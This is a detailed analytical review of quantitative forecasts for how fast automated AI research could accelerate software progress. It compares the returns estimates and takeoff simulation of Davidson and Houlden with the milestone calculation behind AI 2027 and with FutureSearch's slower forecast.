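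In this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from a few discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips would not see these gains grow, so r for a software intelligence explosion would be lower than the historical record suggests. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

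The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is suggestive but weak. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 operations, so their figure for 10^23 extrapolates the trend to 100,000 times more compute. Their method also implies progress of only 2.23-fold a year, well below most other estimates, and it does not cover gains from better data or post-training. Scale also cannot easily explain recent progress, because models' abilities kept improving while training compute barely grew. Epoch AI concludes that higher estimates of the pace of progress make an intelligence explosion more likely, dependence on scale makes it less likely, and the net effect is unclear.

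### Who did the research

Faster progress raises the estimate of r only if research labour and compute did not also grow faster. Suppose that efficiency gains rose from 3.5-fold to sixfold a year. If labour still grew 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.29. But if labour grew almost twofold and compute 7.3-fold, it stays at 0.90, because the extra inputs account for all of the faster progress.

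Inputs are growing quickly. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to experiments. But a company's total use of compute can evidently grow enormously while it trains its models on modest amounts.

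Labour has become even harder to measure, because AI now does part of it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up in the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli thinks that share is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for them, since they can now think of more experiments than they can run. Once he includes the extra compute, he puts AI's share below half.

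This makes a large difference to r. Suppose the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold in a year and AI doubles what each of them gets done, so labour grows 3.2-fold. If efficiency improves sixfold that year and experiment compute grows fourfold, r is 0.86. Leaving out the AI's contribution would give 1.29 and wrongly put the estimate above the threshold. Measured progress has been fastest in recent years, but those are also the years in which headcount is the poorest measure of the research people and AI did together.

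Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of the company's research that AI performs and for how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. If several companies published the same measurements for a few years, researchers could estimate the growth of both inputs instead of inferring it from staff lists and leaked budgets.

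Experiments could separate the effects of causes that grew together, such as larger teams, more chips and better data, which even perfect records could not. A company could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare what they discover, which would measure the weight of compute. It could also repeat Patel and Han's comparison with much larger models, or check how often a method that works in small training runs also works in big ones. If small experiments usually predict what works in large runs, automated researchers could make a lot of progress without more chips. But the decisive tests would have to be as large as the biggest training runs, and only a few companies could afford them.

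## Forethought's forecast, from an adjusted r to a simulated takeoff

Forecasting automated research on a fixed stock of chips requires adjusting the estimates of r from past efficiency gains. Forethought's researchers attempted this in two stages.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote the first for Forethought in March 2025. They illustrate the feedback loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings fits into eight months.

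Eth and Davidson's best guess for the real r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 because experiment compute would stop growing, and concluded that accelerating progress was fairly likely but far from certain. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance at about 50%.

This left open how fast progress would become and how long it would last. Davidson and Houlden addressed both questions in August 2025, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They settled on a median r of 1.2, chose ranges for three other inputs, and simulated the resulting progress.

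### From 1.4 to 1.2

The starting value is Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, and five adjustments follow:

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 | Measured, with a wide interval |
| Count gains in ability as well as efficiency (× 2) | 2.8 | Judgement between two indirect measurements |
| Add post-training (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute (× 0.75) | 3 | Judgement |
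| Stop the move to ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Ratio of two measurements |
| Let returns worsen until AI research is automated (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Extrapolation towards a guessed limit |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency, which Epoch AI measured, into research labour, the unit the simulation uses for software. Doubling training efficiency lets a company train a smarter model on the same chips and run that model with about 30% less compute. The lower compute use is equivalent to half a doubling of research labour. The extra ability adds about 1.2 doublings according to small machine learning experiments, or 2 according to studies of how productivity varies between people. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

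Most of the case for acceleration depends on this choice. If every other step is unchanged, using 1.7 instead of 2 gives a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5.

Davidson later tested the adjustment in the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* His median inputs imply that ten times more effective compute makes AI researchers work four times faster. He then made a second estimate from AI 2027's survey of researchers and Ryan Greenblatt's views on how much compute separates a better expert from a worse one, and got only 2.2 times. Part of the gap may come from Greenblatt's assumption that companies would spend some of the compute on more copies and faster thinking, leaving less for improving ability.

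A commenter made the more basic objection that no number of ordinary researchers may be able to do what a superhuman one does. Davidson replied that the conversion only has to work for small steps in ability. Suppose a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, and tripling the staff makes research 1.5 times faster. If every further step in ability also makes research 1.5 times faster, the model gives the right speed, even when the equivalent number of average researchers is absurd. Nobody has data on whether steps beyond the human range give the same speedup. They could also give a larger one, since an AI that can take in the whole research literature may find easy discoveries that no person could see.

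The second adjustment is for post-training, which here includes prompting and scaffolding. These methods also make models more capable, and OpenAI used them to make o1, its first reasoning model. But the gains they can bring to any one model may soon run out. Davidson and Houlden weigh both points and choose a factor of 1.45, but give no data for it.

The third and fourth adjustments account for the fixed stock of chips. In the past, researchers could run more experiments of a given size every year. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the loss of this advantage. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies could never run many more of these experiments.

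Larger hardware may also have let researchers find methods that work only at a scale nobody had yet explored. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. OpenAI held performance fixed and found that the training compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. Epoch AI had found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. The two measured rates come from studies that covered different years and used different methods, so scale may explain only part of the difference.

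The two hardware adjustments together reduce r by 58%. In the previous section's worked example for language models, counting compute reduced r by two thirds, from 2.7 to 0.90. The forecast's adjustments are therefore only slightly more favorable to acceleration than that example, but r is close enough to the threshold for the difference to matter. Replacing both adjustments with a cut of two thirds would give a final r of about 0.95, which would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

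The last adjustment covers the years before AI research is fully automated. Returns are worse in most fields of technology than in AI software, and AI software may come to resemble those fields as the easy discoveries run out. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten billion times more efficient, or ten factors of ten, and that r falls by a tenth of its starting value with each factor. They expect three factors of ten by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. If full automation came in 2027 instead, r would fall only about half as much, to about 1.4, so earlier automation makes acceleration more likely.

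### Leaving out gains in ability

Because the conversion from ability to labour is so speculative, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone, again starting from 1.4. DeepMind's research on how large a model should be for its training budget implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. This reduces r by up to half, and they round the result to 1.

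Davidson and Houlden then raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 2, because companies have other ways to make models cheaper to run. A company can use distillation, send easy questions to smaller models, delete unneeded parts of a network, store its numbers less precisely, or save intermediate results for reuse. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if the models' ability never improves.

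The check is weaker than it looks because it omits the three downward adjustments made in the main estimate. A fixed stock of chips would also hold back efficiency research, and the returns to that research would also worsen before 2030. Multiplying by the same factors (0.75, 9/16 and 0.7) lowers the range from 1 to 2 down to 0.3 to 0.6. On Davidson and Houlden's numbers, acceleration therefore depends on gains in ability.

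Forethought treats 1.2 as the middle of a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6. The distribution is log-uniform, so equal ratios are equally likely. For example, r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 1.6 and 3.2. About 58% of the probability lies above one, which Forethought reports as a chance of acceleration of about 60%.

### The initial speed-up

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times faster. This is Davidson and Houlden's specific version of ASARA, and they consider it closest to AI 2027's superhuman coder. It provides 900 times as much research labour. They compared several estimates of how much faster software would then improve:

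| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10 |
| The same five estimate each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| AI 2027's survey on working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, for a superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| The growth model, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15 |

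The first two rows come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double the mean to 10 because software supplies only about half of AI progress.

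Most of the five thought the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. But several thought AIs could learn more from the same compute by avoiding subtle mistakes, choosing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. They disagreed about whether small experiments could replace large ones, since some methods work only at large scale.

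These interviews are weak evidence. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thought their views were most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewers also told them to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent pace, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it constant, so the interviewees' answers are probably somewhat too high for the simulation.

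The growth model's figure of 15 is the product of two effects. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, after the penalty for working in parallel. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, with no such penalty.

Davidson and Houlden chose a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these estimates. They argue that weaker AIs will already have made some of the easier improvements, so full automation will add less than a comparison with today's researchers suggests.

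### The distance to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to software's upper limit in two parts.

The first is the gap between AI training and human learning. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a person who learns for 30 years uses about 10^24 operations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. They put the gap at two to six factors of ten.

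The second part is how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning, which Forethought puts at another four to ten factors of ten. One reason the gap may be large is that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Developers of language models would use far more data for a network of that size. If the brain followed the same scaling rules as language models, a smaller network with more data could match it using 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. Better data and learning algorithms could add further gains, but estimates of their size are mostly guesses.

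Software could improve by a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

The remaining input, p, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence about it.

### Running the simulation

Each run picks one value for every input and then repeats four steps:

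1. Double the software and add the time this took to the clock.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.
4. Return to the first step with the new doubling time and the new r.

The first doubling time is three months divided by the initial speed-up. To get the three months, Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include post-training, then halve it because better training also makes AIs smarter. The halving relies on the doubtful conversion from ability to labour, so that conversion affects the starting pace as well as r.

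At the old pace, software doubled four times a year and supplied half of AI progress, so software alone must double eight times to provide a full year of AI progress. If the ceiling is 11 years of progress away at that pace, the middle of the range, software must double 88 times to reach it.

With the middle value of every input, the first doubling takes 11.4 days and the second 11.0. The value of r falls by 0.014 with each doubling and drops below one after 15 doublings, when each takes about 8.6 days. Progress then starts to slow. After a little over seven months, software has doubled 24 times, equal to three years of AI progress. By the end of the first year it has doubled about 35 times, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress, and each doubling takes 17 days.

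With the same r, p and initial speed-up but no ceiling, the model reached infinite software after 11 months. When a ceiling is included, progress is fastest within the first five months, while software is still more than 70 doublings from its limit. Because r starts at only 1.2, even a slow decline soon takes it below one and ends the acceleration.

### What the simulation predicts

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges:

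| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Roughly three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 from the reasoning model o3. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden think progress could easily average three times its recent pace over a year, and might average more than ten times. They rule out thirty times unless AIs discover a fundamentally different way to build AI. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median.

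This table shows which inputs matter by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their middle values. The last two columns give the years' worth of AI progress made in the first year after full automation. With every input at its middle value, the figure is 4.4 years.

| Input | Range | With the lowest value | With the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 (the ceiling) |
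| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Years to the ceiling | 6 to 16 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Parameter p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The returns parameter, r, matters most, followed by the initial speed-up. Setting either to its lowest value has almost the same effect, but even a 32-fold speed-up cannot produce ten years of progress in a year if r is 1.2. There is little evidence about p, but it hardly matters within its range.

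In a comment that Davidson endorsed, Lukas Finnveden explained the two headline probabilities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* If r stayed at exactly one, software would have to improve six times faster than before to fit three years of AI progress into one. The median speed-up is 8 and the median r is 1.2, both above those values, so this outcome is slightly more likely than not. The ceiling is usually too far away to matter, so it lowers the chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

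Making ten years of progress in one year requires both a high r and a distant ceiling. Finnveden found that the chance of this rose to about 60% when he either removed the ceiling or kept it and set r to 3.6. When he kept the ranges for both r and the ceiling but held r constant until software reached the ceiling, the chance was 33%. Letting r fall as software approached the ceiling lowered the chance to about 20%.

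Davidson and Houlden chose the steady fall for simplicity and warn that it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or collapse much earlier, for example if further gains require huge experiments that the company lacks the chips to run. In the comments, Davidson gave a possible early collapse as a reason to doubt the ten-year result. He sees a good chance that r drops below one after only a few factors of ten of improvement, even if r is 4 today and the ceiling is 15 factors of ten away.

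### Starting before full automation

The main simulation begins with a sudden jump in the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden also run a version that starts earlier, when AI makes software progress only 10% faster. This boost rises steadily over five years until it reaches the full initial speed-up used in the main simulation. Compute grows about 4,000-fold over the same five years and then stops growing.

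They change two other inputs to suit the earlier start. They return the median r to 1.7, because the simulation itself now lowers r on the way to full automation, and they set the ceiling three orders of magnitude further from the starting point.

| Result | Main version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 59% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 48% |
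| 10 years in four months | 12% | 24% |

The version with a gradual start gives higher results, almost doubling the chance of ten years of progress in one year, because it uses new values for r and the ceiling. When software is 11 factors of ten from the ceiling, r has fallen only to about 1.34 in the gradual version, whereas the main version starts at that distance with an r of 1.2. Davidson agrees that a gradual start would make the later explosion smaller if the other inputs stayed the same, since AI would use up some of the easy discoveries on the way. Both versions are reasonable ways to apply the same reasoning, but Davidson thinks the gradual one is probably better.

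A third version, in which companies must train new models faster as progress speeds up, gives almost the same results as the main one.

### Guesses in the inputs

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers, but one LessWrong commenter thought it looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. He asked, for example, why an ideal learning algorithm should be only 3 to 30 times better than the brain's when known physical limits allow a factor of millions. Davidson replied that this was the least grounded part of the estimate. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range.

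Another commenter noticed that the listed advantages over human learning multiply to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, although the simulation allowed at most 10. Davidson reran it with a ceiling of 16. The chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of three years in one hardly changed. The three-year result therefore depends much less on the assumed ceiling than the ten-year result does.

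Data is a more serious gap. Much of AI's past progress came from training on text that already existed on the internet, and automated researchers cannot find another supply like it. Davidson agreed that this was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AIs would have to create their own training material, though he pointed out that it could target useful skills much more precisely than ordinary web pages do.

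The model also leaves out growth in compute after full automation, which makes its results too low. Davidson estimated that chips arriving at the usual rate would directly add half a year of AI progress per year, and perhaps a full year if their effect on software research is included. But he and Houlden also assume that people never slow the work down. A company that paused to understand its new models, test their safety or take legal advice would progress more slowly than in any of these runs.

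## Rebuilding AI 2027's takeoff calculation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts from a value for r, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation starts from guesses about the steps between milestones. This calculation is short enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see which guesses matter most.

Lifland told AXRP that the calculation influenced the spacing of the story's milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. It did not produce the story's dates. Rewriting the scenario for a takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have been a lot of work, so the team made few changes.

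### From human-only years to calendar time

Suppose OpenBrain has built a superhuman coder but cannot use it for research. The human staff stays the same size, the company gets no new chips, and it cannot train a model with more compute than it used to train the superhuman coder. The time the staff would need to reach the next milestone is the length of that step in human-only years. This number should already account for ideas getting harder to find.

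Dividing the human-only time for a step by the progress multiplier gives calendar time. If AI makes software research five times faster, a step of four human-only years takes 0.8 years. Lifland explained to AXRP that the division works because it compares humans and AIs at the same stage of research. The team's separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive wrongly assumed that a multiplier of two would double the usual pace of software progress, even though the remaining improvements would be harder to find than the earlier ones.

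The AIs also get better during each step, so the simulation raises the multiplier by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. The multiplier goes from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman researcher, and halfway through the work it is √(5 × 25), or about 11.2.

Let H be the human-only years in a step, m the multiplier at the start, and k the factor by which the multiplier rises. When a fraction x of the work is done, the multiplier is m · k^x, so the next small piece of work, H · dx, takes H · dx/(m · k^x) years. Adding up all the pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives:

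time = (H/m) · (1 − 1/k)/ln k

H/m is the time the step would take if the AIs improved only at the end of it. The rest of the formula is the fraction of that time the step takes when they improve along the way. That fraction is 0.50 if the multiplier rises fivefold and 0.39 if it rises tenfold.

### Four years to the superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first step by asking what a superhuman coder might lack:

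| What the superhuman coder still needs | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| New training tasks that take no more compute than before | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| New training tasks that take much more compute | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |

AI 2027 merged the last three rows into one distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years, and kept the 15% chance of zero.

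The chance of zero reflects how badly people have predicted which skills will be hard for AI. In the two middle cases, the company has to build training tasks for research skills, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs or managing a team of coding agents. Answers to these tasks are hard to grade. But some coding tasks are also hard to grade, such as writing secure code that does what a scientist intended, and a company with a superhuman coder must already have dealt with that problem.

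Those methods may not extend to research. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has an equally simple check for whether a paper matters to its field. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people would overcome such a barrier in years rather than decades, because developers of game-playing AI overcame many similar barriers between AlphaGo and the later EfficientZero.

These estimates are all judgements. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

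### Extending the guess to later milestones

For the later steps, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a formula based on the research stock, which is all the software research done so far, counted in human-only years. They assumed each doubling of the stock multiplies the value of the AIs' labour by the same factor, so equal jumps in ability on a logarithmic scale require equal numbers of doublings.

AI 2027 puts the stock at about 10 years when AI first matches OpenBrain's median researcher. Reaching the superhuman researcher, which is as good as the company's best, takes another 5 years. Four of these cover the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. The fifth covers the step from median researcher to superhuman coder. AI probably matches the median researcher slightly before it becomes a superhuman coder, because very strong coding can make up for fairly weak judgement about experiments.

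The jump from the median researcher to the best one therefore multiplies the stock by 1.5, from 10 to 15. The superintelligent researcher is, by definition, two more such jumps above the best, so the stock must grow by another factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 to about 34. That takes 19 human-only years.

The step to superintelligence has two parts, both measured against the jump from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. Getting further ahead of the best people in the whole field takes slightly less than one such jump, and extending the AI's abilities to every other kind of cognitive work takes about half of one. The total is 1.25 jumps, which Kokotajlo and Lifland raised to 1.5 to allow for changing returns. The formula then takes the stock from 34 to 114 years, an increase of 80.

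AI 2027's published median for this step is 95 years. The hand calculation gives a different figure because the simulation samples two uncertain inputs, the size of the jump and the years from median to best researcher, and the median result need not equal the result calculated from the two median inputs. The 19-year step has only one uncertain input, so the hand calculation matches it exactly.

This calculation depends heavily on the guess that the jump from the median researcher to the best takes 5 years. The supplement also works through a case in which it takes 10. The stock then doubles from 10 to 20 and has to double twice more to reach 80, so the step to the superintelligent researcher takes 60 years instead of 19. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the replacement for this model, calls the old estimate of diminishing returns crude because it came from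 the first human-only time.

### A multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder

A superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which fast coding could still help and multiplied their guesses:

| Effect | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project all the compute when it needs it | 1.5 to 3 |
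| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical copies sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a company's best team normally gets 20% of the compute. Giving it all the compute might make it only 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would often be underused while the team wrote code. If the next experiment were ready almost at once, the team could work about five times faster.

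The product is 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded it down to 5. They thought the estimate might be too low because the list leaves out any help the coder gives in choosing experiments, but also that it might be too high because the same method produced an implausible number for the next milestone.

### A multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher

That implausible number was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. It came from a longer list that also included better choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt it was too high and set it aside. Similarly, the speed-ups that Forethought's five interviewees gave for separate causes multiplied to almost three times their direct estimate of the total.

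Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred two other estimates, which came out at 26 and 24. The first begins with the existing staff and changes it step by step:

- Everyone works 30 times faster, which makes progress 7 times faster.
- The company gets 30 times as many of these workers, for another factor of 3.
- All of them become as good as the company's best researcher, for another 2.5.
- They are mostly copies of one another and share blind spots, which cuts the total roughly in half.

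The factor of 7 is far below 30 because a researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. To estimate how much this slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their normal speed. They lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading companies probably depend more on compute. From that they extrapolated a speed of 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, and 22% of 30 is about 7.

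Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the factor nearly 8, but this error is harmless. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters more, because the unadjusted poll result would make the factor 14. Lifland also wanted to raise the factor to about 10 because AIs do not sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred 7.

The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher, compared with a company where everyone was at the median. The median answer was 6.25. Real companies lie between these extremes, so the gain over a normal staff should be smaller, and they took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

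The other estimate starts from the average answer in Forethought's interviews, a fivefold speed-up of overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, as Davidson and Houlden later did, then multiplied by 2.5 because a superhuman researcher is as good as the company's best employee rather than an average one.

They were surprised that the two estimates agreed so closely, but both contain the same factor of 2.5, from the same eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval for that factor runs from 1.25 to 5. If the true value were at either end, both estimates would be wrong by a factor of two in the same direction.

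### Multipliers above the human range

For the last two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered only research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. They expected better engineering to add little by then. Their survey put the difference in taste between a company's median and best researchers at a factor of 3.25. Two such jumps give 3.25², or about 10, so the superintelligent researcher's multiplier is 250.

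Another 1.25 jumps of that larger size would raise the multiplier about 18-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected diminishing returns, so they chose an eightfold rise instead, which gives a multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence.

The survey covered only differences between people, so both numbers depend on the assumption that improvements in taste remain as valuable above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland support this assumption by arguing that research ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top. The median researcher at a leading company probably has taste at least three times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, and the company's best researcher is about three times better than its median. They speculate that a vastly larger human population would include someone ten times better than anyone alive, and that AI could go further because AI designs can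 vary in more ways than brains can.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's best researchers are at the limit, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the reasoning as highly speculative.

### The result by hand

The formula now needs only the medians:

| Step | Human-only years | Starting multiplier | Rise in multiplier | Time by hand | Published median |
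|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 | 5-fold | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 | 10-fold | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 | 8-fold | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

For the first step, 4/5 × 0.50 gives 0.40 years, or nearly five months. The published figure is lower because the step has a 15% chance of taking no time, which lowers the median from 4 human-only years to about 3.4. The same calculation then gives 0.34 years.

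The three median times add up to 0.85 years, or about ten months, but the simulation's median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and one slow step is enough to delay the whole sequence.

The takeoff contains 118 years of research by a human staff. The first step is only 3% of that work but takes almost half of the ten months, because AI still speeds up research only fairly modestly. The forecast of about a year therefore depends heavily on the first step's 4 years of work and the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. If that multiplier were 3, the first step would take 0.55 years.

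The length of the takeoff also depends on how the multiplier is interpolated between milestones. If it jumped only when each milestone arrived, the same inputs would give a takeoff of 1.9 years. A gradual rise is more plausible, because a company would probably get some benefit from AIs that are almost superhuman researchers, but nobody has measured the shape of that rise.

### Very long tails

The ranges around these medians are enormous:

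| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Calendar years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 1.5 to 10, with a separate 15% chance of 0 | 0 to 0.95 |
| SAR to SIAR | 2.3 to 380 | 0.04 to about 6 |
| SIAR to ASI | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 0.01 to more than 100 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland list 56 years as the upper end for the middle step, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Putting 380 human-only years into the formula gives 5.9 calendar years, and the upper end of the interval in their summary has the superintelligent researcher arriving by 2034.

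The long tails come from the research stock formula. If the jump from the median researcher to the best takes 25 years instead of 5, the stock has to grow 3.5-fold for that jump and then 12-fold for the next step, which lengthens the next step from 19 years to almost 400. In the final step, the size of the jump is an exponent, so raising it from 1.5 to 7.5, the top of its 80% interval, lengthens the step from 80 human-only years to about 15,000. If both inputs are at the top of their intervals, the formula gives more than 60 billion years.

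Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper bound of a million years is probably too high, though they add that software progress could conceivably slow that much if training compute never grew. The simulation keeps OpenBrain's compute at its March 2027 level for as long as the takeoff lasts. So in a run where superintelligence takes more than a century, better software was not enough and the company would have needed more chips.

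The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations, along with the missing growth in compute. One of their preferred methods gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the superhuman researcher's multiplier, but every run uses 25. With a multiplier of 8, and later multipliers reduced in proportion, the hand calculation gives a takeoff of about two years. With 139, it gives less than four months. Both calculations use the same median human-only years, so the published distribution is too narrow around its centre, even though its upper tail is too long.

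In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They considered this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland published independent estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch beside their own for AI 2027. Four of the forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years (interval 0 to 2.1) for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Three gave a median of 1 year (interval 0.1 to 2.1) for the next step. The two medians add up to about a year and a half, compared with seven months in the main forecast.

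FutureSearch's forecasters estimated that the second step would take 11.5 human-only years, with an interval from 1.75 to 27, well below the main forecast's 19. With AI 2027's multipliers, that work would take about two months. For it to take a year, the multiplier would have to start at about 4.5, which is less than Kokotajlo and Lifland give even a superhuman coder. This comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions put to three people, but it suggests that the main disagreement is about how much AI speeds up research rather than how hard the research is.

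FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) gives a commercial reason for expecting a much slower takeoff. The scenario depends on a leading company spending most of its resources on AI for internal use, but in October 2025 only Anthropic seemed to be focusing on faster research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products. This reason is weaker now that OpenAI also uses agents for research and publishes measurements of how well they perform.

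Another reason is the time it takes to produce training data. Schwarz argues in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that if a software task takes a person six months, and people have to write the examples or check the answers, it is hard to see how training an AI to do the task could take much less than six months. He was forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive. This was FutureSearch's biggest disagreement with the other forecasters, and it added 14 months to the forecast. The same delay could affect the later steps, because research is even harder to check than code. It would matter less if AIs could do the checking, but the company would then have to trust their judgement on work its staff had not verified.

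In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), Schwarz moved his forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. He still considered the research bottlenecks and commercial distractions real, but asked whether they would slow development as much as he had expected.

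## Whether AI 2027 assumes accelerating returns

The milestones in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation imply a value for r, although r is not an input. Each step pairs an amount of human research with a rise in the progress multiplier, and r relates the two. With the median inputs, r is above one at every step, so the takeoff model assumes accelerating progress even though it also assumes that ideas get harder to find. A separate model, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, left out that difficulty by mistake.

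### From milestones to r

Suppose a human staff of constant size works with a fixed stock of chips, so research input never changes. The law of motion then says that dS/dt is proportional to S^(1−β). Solving it gives software that grows as a power of the research stock K, counted in human-only years:

S ∝ K^(1/β)

The progress multiplier m is proportional to S^p, where p = λα. Substituting S gives:

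m ∝ K^(p/β) = K^r

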